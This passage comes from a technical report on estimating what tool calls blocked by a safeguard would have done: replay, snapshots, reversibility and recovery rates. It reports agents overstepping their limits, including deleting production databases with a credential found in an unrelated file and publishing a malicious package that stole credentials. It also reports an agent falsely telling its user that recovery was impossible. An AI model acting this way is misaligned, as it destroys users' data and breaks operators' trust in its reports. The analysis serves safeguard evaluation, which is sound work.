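The snapshot identifier is useful only while the operator keeps the snapshot. A log of later changes also helps, because the analyst can apply them to the snapshot and reconstruct the state at any moment when the call might have run. Zheng and colleagues kept such a log in their PostgreSQL test, recording the old and new contents of every changed row.

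The version numbers should come from the software that served the data, because Phi-4-mini often misreported them. Lyu and colleagues also save a digest of each value, a short fingerprint that shows whether the value has changed but not what it was. Their whole record averaged 7.4 kilobytes per run, even with 48 extra reads, so storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

The operator should record exactly what the approval covered, what it depended on and when it would have expired, not just that someone approved the call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

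The time needs its own entry because many programs read the clock as they run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs an agent's run from its log. In the system's strict mode, the replay fails if a step reads the current time. An analyst who reruns a blocked call should supply the saved time instead of the current time.

The same system saves each tool's reply under the tool's name and arguments, and reuses it when a replay makes an identical call. This works for anything the agent looked up before the block, but not for the blocked call or anything after it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that saved replies are not enough if the agent makes different queries on the second run, and recommends an explicit rule for handling them.

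Existing replay software may not be able to recover the missing outcome. *NovaFabric* (2026) can rerun a recorded command using saved replies from models and tools. It also has an experimental mode for changing what happened, which passes a substituted model reply to the rerun program, but a substituted tool call changes only the new record. An analyst therefore couldn't use it to see how the program would have continued if a blocked tool call had succeeded.

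Some of this information is useful immediately after a block because it affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after 1,839 blocks, in cases where retrying would have been unsafe. When the explanation included only a version change and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. The rate was 26.6% when the current state replaced the copy, and 1.6% when the explanation also included the failed condition and its current value.

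## What would people have done after the action?

An analyst who computes a blocked call's effect with the right snapshot and the right time still doesn't know r, the responses that would have followed. If a call would have deleted a folder of invoices, the result might have been a minute's annoyance or a failed audit, depending on who noticed the folder was missing, who could restore it, and what people had done in the meantime.

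### One command, two outcomes

On 13 April 2026, a customer of the cloud hosting company Railway had a database that wouldn't start because two storage volumes were attached in the same place. The customer removed one with the `volumeDelete` command, but that volume held the live data. In a thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked Railway whether it could recover the volume (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently. The thread records no recovery, and it later closed automatically. Nothing in it suggests that an AI agent ran the command.

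Eleven days later, an AI agent sent the same command. The agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, in nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

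The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. But the company also keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of events such as hardware failure. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that PocketOS got all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact.

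An analyst working from Railway's documentation would have correctly predicted that this call would delete the volume, but would probably also have wrongly recorded the loss as permanent. PocketOS got its data back from copies that it could not see, and Railway's staff had to decide to use them.

It isn't clear why the two customers had such different experiences. Railway may not have had a usable copy of the first volume, or the first customer may have got help elsewhere. Publicity could also have mattered, since Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the first customer's thread had only one reply from staff.

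### Harm before and after recovery

Two other incidents resembled the one at PocketOS. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to remove duplicate cloud resources. The agent unpacked an old archive containing Terraform's record of the live platform and then ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted everything in that record. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) that the visible snapshots were gone too, but that Amazon's support staff found one that didn't appear in his console.

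In the third incident, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building. SaaStr writes that the agent then wrongly claimed recovery was impossible, which nearly stopped anyone from trying. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, who had been working with the agent, recovered the data manually.

| Incident | Immediate effect | Harm before recovery | Harm after recovery |
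|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the backups stored with it deleted | Three months of bookings and new sign-ups missing, and rental firms working by hand | Data restored, after more than 30 hours of disruption |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, network and visible snapshots deleted | Two and a half years of coursework missing, and the platform offline | Data restored after about 24 hours, with a cloud bill about 10% higher |
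| SaaStr, July 2025 | 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles deleted | An app with no data, and an owner who had been told it was gone for good | Data restored, after time spent on the recovery |

*Harm before recovery* is the damage before anyone repairs it. It measures how bad a situation the call would have created, which matters to someone deciding how much to rely on backups and other people's help. *Harm after recovery* is the damage that remains once people have restored what they can, including losses from the interruption and the repair. It measures how much worse off people would have ended up, so it is the figure needed to claim that a block prevented a loss.

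The two can be far apart. Suppose a deletion would have destroyed data worth L, the interruption and repair would have cost k whether or not the repair worked, and the chance of full recovery was p. The expected harm after recovery is

k + (1 − p)L

If L is £100,000 and k is £5,000, the expected harm is £15,000 when p is 0.9 and £75,000 when p is 0.3. An exact diff can help estimate L but provides almost no information about p.

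Incident databases can make temporary data loss look permanent. Grigorev had his data back on 27 February, but the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), dated 7 March, reads as though he had lost it for good. PocketOS also recovered its data in full, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who used them to estimate the harm a blocked deletion would have done would count two full recoveries as permanent losses.

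### Five classes of reversibility

An operator could try to record in advance who can undo what. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help.
3. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

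An audit log might meet the first requirement but not the others. PocketOS did not meet either of the first two on its own, and only Railway could supply what was missing.

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements in a five-level scale, which they applied to 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | What it means | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% |
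| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it beyond recovery, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or make good | 21.5% |

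An unrecognised call counts as R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These shares don't account for how often agents use each tool, so they don't mean that a fifth of calls are irreversible.

Some related papers define reversibility differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much, so the label can depend on the available budget. *POLAR* (2026) scores each call based on the actions available to reverse it. Compensation scores lower than a true inverse, in proportion to what it fails to restore, and an external side effect scores zero.

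The labels in the registry are drafts, and the evidence for them is thin. An AI helped draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools, were higher (less reversible) for 67 and were lower for six. An AI had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved those in batches.

The match rate was about 51% partly because the sample included every tool in the two smallest classes. If each class's match rate held across the whole registry, about 74% of the tools would match. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the review wasn't independent.

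Of the 34 sampled tools that the registry put in R4, 30 kept that label, but only one of the 31 tools in R1 kept its label. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. People can apparently agree fairly well on what a tool changes and still disagree about whether anyone could put it right.

### Restoring the old state can erase later work

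Later changes can make recovery harmful, as well as putting a preview out of date. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent had changed and a colleague had then edited in a different paragraph. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's change:

- Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work.
- Restoring it only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit left the file alone, so the colleague's work survived but so did the agent's change.
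- A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's.

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge also left a conflict in the file for somebody to resolve.

In one git test, an agent had saved its work as a commit, which is a recorded set of changes. The usual way to undo this is to move the branch back by one commit. That worked if nothing else had happened, but if a colleague had made a commit afterwards, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge that was in progress, and undoing the commit restored the files but lost git's record of the merge.

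The researchers also used SQLite, a small database built into many programs. Deleting a table normally undoes the agent's call that created it. But when someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an analyst comparing the two states would have called the recovery perfect.

Updates to existing rows raised a different problem because the tool committed each one before it replied. Unlike the rollbacks before a commit described earlier, a rollback after the reply could not undo the update. The researchers could restore the old values if they had saved them and nobody had changed the same row since.

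Whether someone can recover an unfinished draft after an agent closes a browser tab depends on the browser and the type of editor, which the call doesn't include. Reopening the tab restored plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost text from a richer editor.

These experiments used tiny artificial files and databases, and the researchers chose the cases to expose particular faults. The results show that a restoration can destroy someone's work, but not how often this happens. The danger probably grows the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, since people do more work that a restoration could overwrite. PocketOS may well have faced this danger, because Crane had put the firms back to work on the three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the full database. Any bookings the firms made in between would have had to be merged into the recovered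 database.

An analyst with a log of the changes made after a blocked call can see which ones touched the files or rows the call would have affected. If the call had run, a careless restoration could have erased those changes, although people might then have done different work.

### Getting money back

Suppose a safeguard stops an agent from paying £8,000 into the wrong account. If the bank would have accepted the payment, the immediate effect is simple to compute. But the payer's permanent loss depends on how soon someone would have noticed the mistake, what the banks would have done, and whether the recipient would have agreed to return the money.

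The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. According to Security Point Break (2026), which summarises the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), there were 3,900 incidents in 2025 involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, of which $679 million (58%) was frozen. For transfers within the United States, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* lists 3,574 incidents with losses of about $833 million, of which about $507 million was frozen. In the other cases, roughly 53% of the money was frozen.

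The FBI's domestic "recovery rate" of 61% is the share of money that was frozen, which victims may still have to get back. It is also a share of dollars rather than cases, so a few large cases could change it a lot. The team forwards a case to the receiving bank only if the case meets certain criteria.

Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land, and the frozen money is about 3% of that. For ordinary bank transfers, 3% is too low an estimate, because many of those losses weren't transfers that the team could have frozen. The percentage depends heavily on which losses are counted.

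Figures on honest mistakes have the same problem. South Korea's public deposit insurer, KDIC, helps people recover money they sent to the wrong account. *1.6 Billion KRW Mistakenly Transferred by 1,299 People Recovered* (Song) reports 5,281 applications in 2021, the scheme's first year. Of these, 2,227 were eligible, and 1,299 people had their money back by the end of the year. That was 25% of applications or 58% of eligible cases, with the other 928 eligible cases still open. *Deposit Insurance Corporation Returns 4.8 Billion Won of Mistaken Transfers* (Lee) reports 3,862 returns from 12,669 applications, or 30%, by the end of August 2022.

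According to KDIC's *Support for Recovery of Misdirected Money Transfers*, senders must first ask their own bank to get the money returned, and can apply to KDIC only if that fails. KDIC then contacts the recipient and, if the recipient refuses, asks a court to order repayment. It deducts its costs from whatever it recovers, so even successful applicants lose some money.

People can have ordinary reasons for not returning money sent to them by mistake. Asia Economy's *'Error Remittance Return Support' Limit Raised for Three Months* describes a man whose bank told him that the recipient was "unreachable". The recipient had thought the bank's call was a scam, and returned the money after KDIC made contact. The process took just over a month, though a lawyer had predicted four to six months.

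Neither set of figures applies directly to an agent's blocked payment. The FBI's figures are closer if the agent had fallen for a fraud that somebody would have reported quickly. KDIC's are closer if the agent had mistyped an account number and the bank couldn't resolve it. If the agent was about to pay a regular supplier twice, the supplier would probably have returned the money or credited it to the next invoice, so both sets of figures would overstate the chance of a loss.

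### Messages and readers

Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete the message, because information, unlike money, can't be returned once someone has read it. Deleting the message still helps by preventing more people from reading it.

Suppose an agent tries to email a list of salaries to 60 clients instead of to the payroll firm, but is blocked. The analyst can name all 60 clients and reproduce the list. But if the agent had sent the email and a manager had withdrawn it five minutes later, the harm would have depended on who had opened it by then and whether they had passed it on. The analyst can't observe either because nobody received the email. The company could roughly estimate how many clients would have opened it from how quickly they opened earlier emails, though they may open and forward a list of salaries faster than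 a newsletter.

A company can sometimes make disclosed information useless to the people who read it. If the agent had sent a password, the company could have changed it, but that would have been too late if somebody had already used it. The company could not do the same for salaries or a medical diagnosis.

Many calls disclose information only as a side effect. For example, moving a meeting in a shared calendar may notify everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify such a call by whether the agent can move the meeting back, and do not cover the notifications. This is reasonable for most meetings, but not if a client sees the notice and cancels a flight.

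### Can past recovery rates fill the gap?

The three agent incidents above are too poor a sample to give a recovery rate for blocked calls. All three ended with the data restored, which would suggest a rate of 100%, but they are well-known stories, and not every incident gets reported. People rarely write about a deletion they quickly reversed, which makes recovery look rarer than it is. A company that lost everything may prefer to keep quiet, which makes recovery look more common, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

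Even a better sample would include people with very different access to help. In May 2026, another Railway customer believed that Railway's own AI agent had replaced a full volume with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). About a week later, staff confirmed that the data was still there and that a service failure had corrupted the database's log. They recommended making a backup before attempting a repair, but the customer's cheaper plan didn't include backups. The repair command then failed because it needed a different user account. At the end of the thread, the data was intact but the customer still couldn't use it. Grigorev, by contrast, paid for faster support around midnight and had a reply in about 40 minutes.

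Recovery rates also go out of date when platforms change. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions made through `volumeDelete` by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April could now undo the same command. For a similar call blocked today, the main uncertainty is whether anyone would have noticed within two days, and recovery rates from before the change don't measure that.

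The selective labels problem also applies here. Recovery rates come only from calls that ran, and a safeguard may block the calls that are hardest to undo.

Operators can test whether they could have restored the data from a backup. After his incident, Grigorev set up a nightly job that builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that a simple query works on it. An operator who does this and saves the result with each blocked call knows whether a working copy existed at the time. For the shop whose agent proposed deleting 1,204 inactive customers, a tested backup from the night before would limit the permanent loss to whatever had changed since, such as that morning's phone orders, if someone noticed the deletion before the backup expired. The manager can probably estimate the chance of that better than someone relying on a table of past incidents, because it depends on who at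 the shop uses those records and how often.

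## How far would the effects have spread?

Software also responds to changes, often within seconds and before any person has noticed them. Suppose an agent updating an online shop's prices proposes to change a lamp from £40 to £4, and a safeguard blocks the call. The diff is a single number, but other programs at the shop use that number:

- A database trigger recalculates the price of three bundles that include the lamp. A test on a copy of the database would show the new prices.
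- A webhook, which is an automatic message from one system to another, sends the new price to an online marketplace. An analyst can reproduce the message, but the marketplace's own software decides what happens next.
- A scheduled job runs at 2 a.m. and emails subscribers a list of everything discounted by more than half. The lamp would have been on the list only if nobody had corrected the price by then.

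The analyst can trace these effects by looking up which programs read the price, running them on the copy, and repeating this for anything they change. The search ends when a round produces no new changes or reaches a system the analyst can't copy, such as the marketplace.

Some chains feed themselves. For example, the shop might have a program that matches the marketplace's lowest price while a rival's program undercuts the shop's. If each change sets off m further changes on average, the expected total, including the first change, is

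1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 20 when m is 0.95. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the changes continue until something stops them, such as a minimum price. Someone who knows the first change exactly and has a good estimate of m can therefore still be wrong about the total by a factor of two.

### One write, every region

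On 12 June 2025, a small database write disrupted Google Cloud. Google's incident report (reposted by its customer Ventrata and quoted in Willison, 2025) traces the failure to Service Control, which checks quotas and policies. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a local database.

1. On 29 May, Google added a new policy check to Service Control and introduced it region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so the fault stayed hidden.
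2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database.
3. The database copied the change to every region within seconds.
4. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly.

The disruption lasted three hours, according to thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*, which reposts Google's status notice. Most regions recovered within two hours, after Google bypassed the faulty check. One large region in the central United States took longer because a database there was overloaded.

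According to the notice, the write came from an automated quota update. If an AI agent had proposed the same write and a safeguard had blocked it, an analyst's findings would have depended on how much of the system they tested.

| Test | What it would have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Diff of one region's policies | A policy with blank fields | The copies in other regions, and the crashes |
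| Diff of every region's policies | The same blank fields everywhere | The crashes |
| Service Control running on the changed policies | The crashes | How long the outage would have lasted, the overload, and the losses to customers |

Neither diff would have looked alarming, but the crash was computable because the blank fields led to the same fault in every region. Google normally switches on new features gradually, starting with its internal projects. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company as saying that, had this protection been in place, "the issue would have been caught in staging", meaning in a test environment.

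But the analyst's copy would have had to include the version of Service Control that was running that day. The same write in mid-May would probably have done nothing, because the faulty code wasn't there yet. A long record of harmless policy changes would have been misleading for the same reason.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

The Google write spread through one company's own systems, which that company could in principle have copied. Published software can reach systems that nobody involved has heard of. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded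 and ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it.

If a safeguard had blocked the publication, an analyst could have worked out what the package was called, what it contained, and that anyone could have installed it. The analyst could not have computed the number 15, which depended on who installed the package during that hour and on how quickly PyPI removed it.

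At least one of the 15 was a security company's automatic scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. According to Anthropic, the model didn't know that the company existed. The package sent back some of the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. Even a perfect forecast of the number of installations would have been a poor measure of the damage, since a single installation led to further break-ins.

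An analyst could roughly estimate the likely number from how often systems download other new packages in their first hour. That might work fairly well for scanners that install nearly everything. It would work less well for people, who might look for one package and ignore another.

### Replaying what everyone else did

When the operator controls the system, the analyst often has a log of what everyone else did after the block. In the lamp example, the analyst could restore the shop's database, change the price to £4, and replay that afternoon's orders, deliveries and staff edits in their original order.

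This works only if the other activity would have been the same had the call run. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *exogenous trace* assumption, where the trace is the recorded activity. The assumption is reasonable for the deliveries but not for the orders. If the log contains 12 orders for the lamp at £40, the replay would show 12 orders at £4 and a loss of £432, but the lower price might have attracted hundreds of orders.

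Alomar and colleagues measured how much this assumption can matter, using more than 230,000 video streaming sessions from Puffer, a research service. A video player downloads a film in short chunks, and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each one. They wanted to predict how sessions recorded with one algorithm would have gone with another.

Plain replay keeps the recorded download speeds and changes only the algorithm's choices. But the recorded speeds depend partly on the old algorithm's choices. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that chooses smaller chunks can get a lower speed from the same line.

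Puffer had assigned algorithms to sessions at random, so the researchers could leave out one algorithm's sessions, predict its results from the others, and check the prediction against the sessions left out. When predicting the share of time viewers spent waiting for a stalled video, plain replay was off by 49–68%. CausalSim, which corrects for the algorithm's effect on the speeds, was off by 2–28%.

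Plain replay also got the direction wrong in a live test. It predicted that a retuned algorithm would stall 1.34 times as much as an established one, but when the researchers deployed the retuned algorithm on Puffer, it stalled about 0.7 times as much. CausalSim had correctly predicted an improvement but somewhat overestimated its size.

CausalSim treats each recorded speed m as the result of the algorithm's choice a and a condition u, such as the capacity of the line, which the choice doesn't affect. In the simplest version, m = a × u. Each session ran with only one algorithm, but sessions were assigned to algorithms at random, so the average u should be about the same for every algorithm. Suppose the average speed is 3 megabits per second with algorithm A and 2 with algorithm B. B's value of a must then be two-thirds of A's, so a session that ran at 4.5 with A would have run at 3 with B.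 The real system uses neural networks to learn a more complicated relationship.

This correction would be hard to apply to blocked calls because it needs a randomised trial. An operator could let a random sample of low-risk calls run, but letting half of all suspected database deletions run to improve an estimate would be reckless. The method also fails if the action changes the underlying conditions. For example, sending a video by a different network route changes the capacity that CausalSim assumes is fixed.

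Uncorrected simulation did well when the old and new algorithms made similar choices, and became less accurate as their choices diverged. Plain replay may therefore be good enough when others used little of what the blocked call would have changed. To check this, the analyst can search the log for reads of data the call would have changed. If a program read the data, the analyst can rerun it with the changed value, but if a customer did, the analyst has to estimate what the customer would have done. Anything that depended on that customer's order then becomes uncertain too, such as the stock level and the supplier's next delivery.

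### The agent's next steps

If the lamp call had run, the agent would have received a success message and then moved on to the next product, or perhaps looked at the page and corrected its mistake. The tool's code doesn't determine which, because the agent samples its next action from a language model.

The log contains what the agent did after the block, which can vary a lot. Ahad and colleagues ran an agent on 14 tasks with one guardrail and exposed it to text meant to redirect it. The guardrail blocked 13 proposals that the user had not authorised, and in 12 of these cases the agent still achieved the authorised outcome. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and none of those runs achieved the authorised outcome. These are small numbers from repeated runs of a few tasks, so they are weak evidence about other agents. But they are observations of what followed a block, whereas what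 would have followed the call has to be simulated.

One simulated run isn't enough to show how far a blocked action's effects would have spread, because an agent restarted from the same point may act differently. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted software repair agents partway through their tasks and let the same model continue from the same history. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word and is often expected to give repeatable results. One small model still departed from its original path in 90–96% of restarts, and another did so in about half. Errors in rebuilding the starting points probably don't explain this, because 99.99% of the 11,702 commands used to rebuild them gave the same return code as before.

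None of the 359 restarts changed whether the agent solved its task, but this is only weak evidence that the different paths don't matter. The models solved just 0–3% of the tasks in the first place, so there were hardly any successes to lose. The shop simulation by Canale and Soulis, in which restarting the same agent sometimes changed the outcome, is better evidence.

The analyst also needs the model that proposed the blocked call. When Gonuguntla switched to a different model 30% of the way through a run, the new path matched an average of only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps before diverging. An operator who replaces models every few months may no longer have the original.

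Reweighting logged runs is an unreliable substitute for simulation when runs are long, as Gonuguntla explains. This method uses runs in which a similar call went through and gives more weight to those whose later steps this agent would have been likely to take. Each run's weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. If every ratio is 1.25, the weight after 50 steps is about 70,000, so a single run can outweigh all the others. The logs may also lack many of the agent's likely actions, because a language model can write almost any command.

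*Causal Agent Replay* instead runs the agent forward many times from the chosen step and reports how often each outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. If the agent corrects the lamp's price in 3 of 20 simulated continuations, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. With 30 corrections in 200 continuations, the interval narrows to about 11% to 21%.

The interval covers only sampling randomness, not any difference in behavior between the simulated tools and the real ones. *Causal Agent Replay* used mock tools and left real ones with side effects out of scope. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes another risk, that when a language model simulates the tools, its predictions can drift further from reality with each step.

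### Setting a horizon

A *horizon* is the limit beyond which the analyst claims nothing about a call's effects. It should specify a time limit, which systems the estimate covers, and how many of the agent's later steps it includes. A time limit alone isn't enough because the analyst might be able to follow the lamp's price through the shop's own database all night but lose track of it at the marketplace within a second.

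An analyst can reasonably stop tracing effects just before the first event that they can neither look up nor rerun. For the lamp, that event might be a customer's decision to buy it.

The operator can also test how long a simulation stays accurate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends that researchers measure how often a restored run agrees with a reference run, and compare the result with a margin set in advance. The paper is about explaining agents' failures, but an operator could do the same with calls that ran, by restoring the state before each call, simulating what followed, and comparing the simulation with what happened. If the required agreement is 95%, and the simulation matches 99% of the time after one minute, 96% after ten minutes and 81% after an hour, then ten minutes is the longest of these horizons that meets the requirement.

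Restored runs have to be compared with the real run. The same paper reports a test that restored 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When the failure rate was 20%, the restored runs differed from the original in 20 of the 24 cases, because the snapshots didn't record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another every time, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. Restoring the position in the sequence as well made all 24 match.

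Testing with calls that ran can mislead, because the log of what followed already contains the responses to the call. If the lamp had really gone on sale for £4, the log would include the rush of orders and replaying it would reproduce them, but the log after a blocked call contains no such orders. For a fair test, the operator should remove everything that responded to the call and see whether the simulation can regenerate it. Even then, the horizon may be too long for blocked calls if they would have set off more reactions than the calls a safeguard lets through.

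The operator should set the horizon before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could make the safeguard look useful by extending the horizon until it includes some harm, or useless by shortening it until it includes none.

For the lamp, the final statement might read: "If nobody had corrected the price before 2 a.m., the call would have changed the prices of the lamp and three bundles, sent the new price to one marketplace, and put the lamp in an email to 4,180 subscribers. This estimate does not cover orders, the marketplace's response or the agent's later actions." The analyst can report the simulated continuations separately, as a distribution.

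An analyst should record effects beyond the horizon as unknown, not as zero. If someone had blocked the PyPI package and the analyst had set the horizon at publication, the estimate would have been accurate but omitted all 15 installations.

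## How much of the missing outcome is recovered, and how should it be counted?

*Lumen-bench* gives some idea of what an analyst gets from replaying stored calls in bulk. It gave 30 language models 21 ordinary office tools and 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as hiding a patient's bad reaction to a drug. A simulator answered each tool call with a made-up result. The researchers later ran the stored calls from the 16,822 responses that contained a substantive call against a synthetic organisation with 100 job candidates, 50 employees, 30 medical records and a few files. Each response started from a fresh copy of the organisation.

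A separate model had already judged what each response was trying to do:

| Judge's label | Responses | Share that changed the state |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with the harmful request | 14,499 | 74.2% |
| Objected in words but made the harmful call anyway | 1,441 | 69.3% |
| Used the tools defensively, for example to report the request | 685 | 97.7% |
| Unclear | 197 | 44.7% |

A state change is therefore a bad sign of harm in both directions. Defensive calls nearly always changed something, because a report to the compliance department is itself a new record. About a quarter of the compliant responses changed nothing. By the judge's labels, 94% of the responses that changed the state were harmful, and so were 97% of those that didn't. (Both shares are high because every request was harmful.)

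The replay software also tried to identify defensive changes by searching each message's recipient for words like "compliance" or "legal". This rule labelled only 99 of the 669 defensive responses that changed something as purely defensive.

A "no change" result didn't mean that a call was safe, either. When a user asked Qwen3-14B to exclude trainees from poor backgrounds, it filtered on two fields that the synthetic records didn't have, so the replay excluded nobody. If a company's database had those fields, the same call might have excluded dozens of people.

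In another case, a user asked Qwen3-32B to exclude all single mothers from a selection process. The model reported that it had excluded 20 candidates and that 18 remained, but it had taken those numbers from the simulator's made-up reply. When the researchers replayed the call, it excluded 8 of the 100 synthetic candidates. The replayed count is better because it comes from applying a definite rule to definite records, but those records belong to an invented organisation.

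Some of the simulated tools only log an attempt. The deletion tool, for example, logs a deletion even if no such file exists, so the total of 1,602 deleted files may include files that were never there. The totals can also be too low. They include no payments, although in one of the paper's case studies a model called the payment tool to bribe an environmental inspector with 50,000 reais.

No safeguard had blocked any of these calls, so the results say nothing about how often a safeguard is right.

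### Two counts that don't divide

Sankar and colleagues tested a safeguard on simulated customer service tasks, where it stopped 1,702 calls. Without the safeguard, agents working on the same tasks made at least 33 calls that its rules forbid and that changed the state. The ratio of 33 to 1,702, about 2%, isn't necessarily the share of blocks that prevented a forbidden change.

One problem is that the numbers come from different runs. The 1,702 blocks come from 2,780 runs with the safeguard, and the 33 calls come from 1,390 runs without the safeguard. In half of the runs with the safeguard, the agent got an explanation after each block. Doubling the 33 to match the number of runs wouldn't fix the problem, because the agents and simulated customers vary from run to run, and two runs of the same task can diverge before the safeguard blocks anything.

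Blocked agents also retry the same action. In the runs without explanations, the safeguard blocked 983 calls for only 620 distinct actions. An unguarded agent that cancels a flight has no reason to cancel it again, so its one success can correspond to several blocks in a guarded run.

Many of the blocked calls would have done nothing. The safeguard stopped 551 of the 1,702 blocked calls because they were invalid, mostly because a telecom agent had tried to use tools on the customer's phone. Agents running without the safeguard made 312 invalid calls, none of which executed. Software faults caused another 72 blocks, and 164 came only from rules stricter than the benchmark's policy.

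The figure of 33 is too low because it leaves out one of the most common reasons for a block, which is that the customer hadn't confirmed a change. The safeguard stopped 338 calls for that reason, but the unguarded runs had no confirmation screen, so they couldn't be checked for the same fault.

The benchmark is a simulator, so Sankar and colleagues could have run each blocked call on a copy of the simulator's state and counted the changes directly. Instead, they replayed 1,613 of the blocked calls through the safeguard's rules to confirm the decisions and look for similar calls that the rules would allow.

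Their tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, come closer to what an analyst wants. Each guarded run and its unguarded counterpart started from the same saved state, and the agent always chose the most likely next word. In 82.8% of pairs, the two transcripts matched exactly up to the first call the safeguard would stop, so the unguarded run contains the real Y(1) for that call. The researchers used the pairs to count types of forbidden call and didn't report the calls' effects, but the design could supply them. The design works only for the first block in a run, and only where someone can safely run the whole task without a safeguard.

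A forbidden call can also fail because of some other barrier. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% under one kind of stress but completed them at a rate of only 41%, because checks in the environment stopped the rest. If a safeguard in front of those checks had blocked every attempt, about half of its blocks would have made no difference.

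### Counting 1,000 blocked calls

In a hypothetical example, an operator has a log of 1,000 blocked calls. The analyst has already merged repeated attempts at the same action, because an agent can delete a folder only once, however many times it tries. The analyst computes the calls' effects where possible and sorts the calls into four groups.

| What the analyst finds | Calls | Harmful at least | Harmful at most |
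|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful on the diff alone, such as deleting the only copy of a signed contract | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless on the diff alone, such as deleting an empty temporary folder | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependent on people or other systems, such as an email to a client | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Not computable, for example because nobody kept a snapshot | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| All blocked calls | 1,000 | 180 | 540 |

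The safeguard's precision, the share of the actions it blocked that would have caused harm, is therefore between 18% and 54%. Based on the log alone, it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

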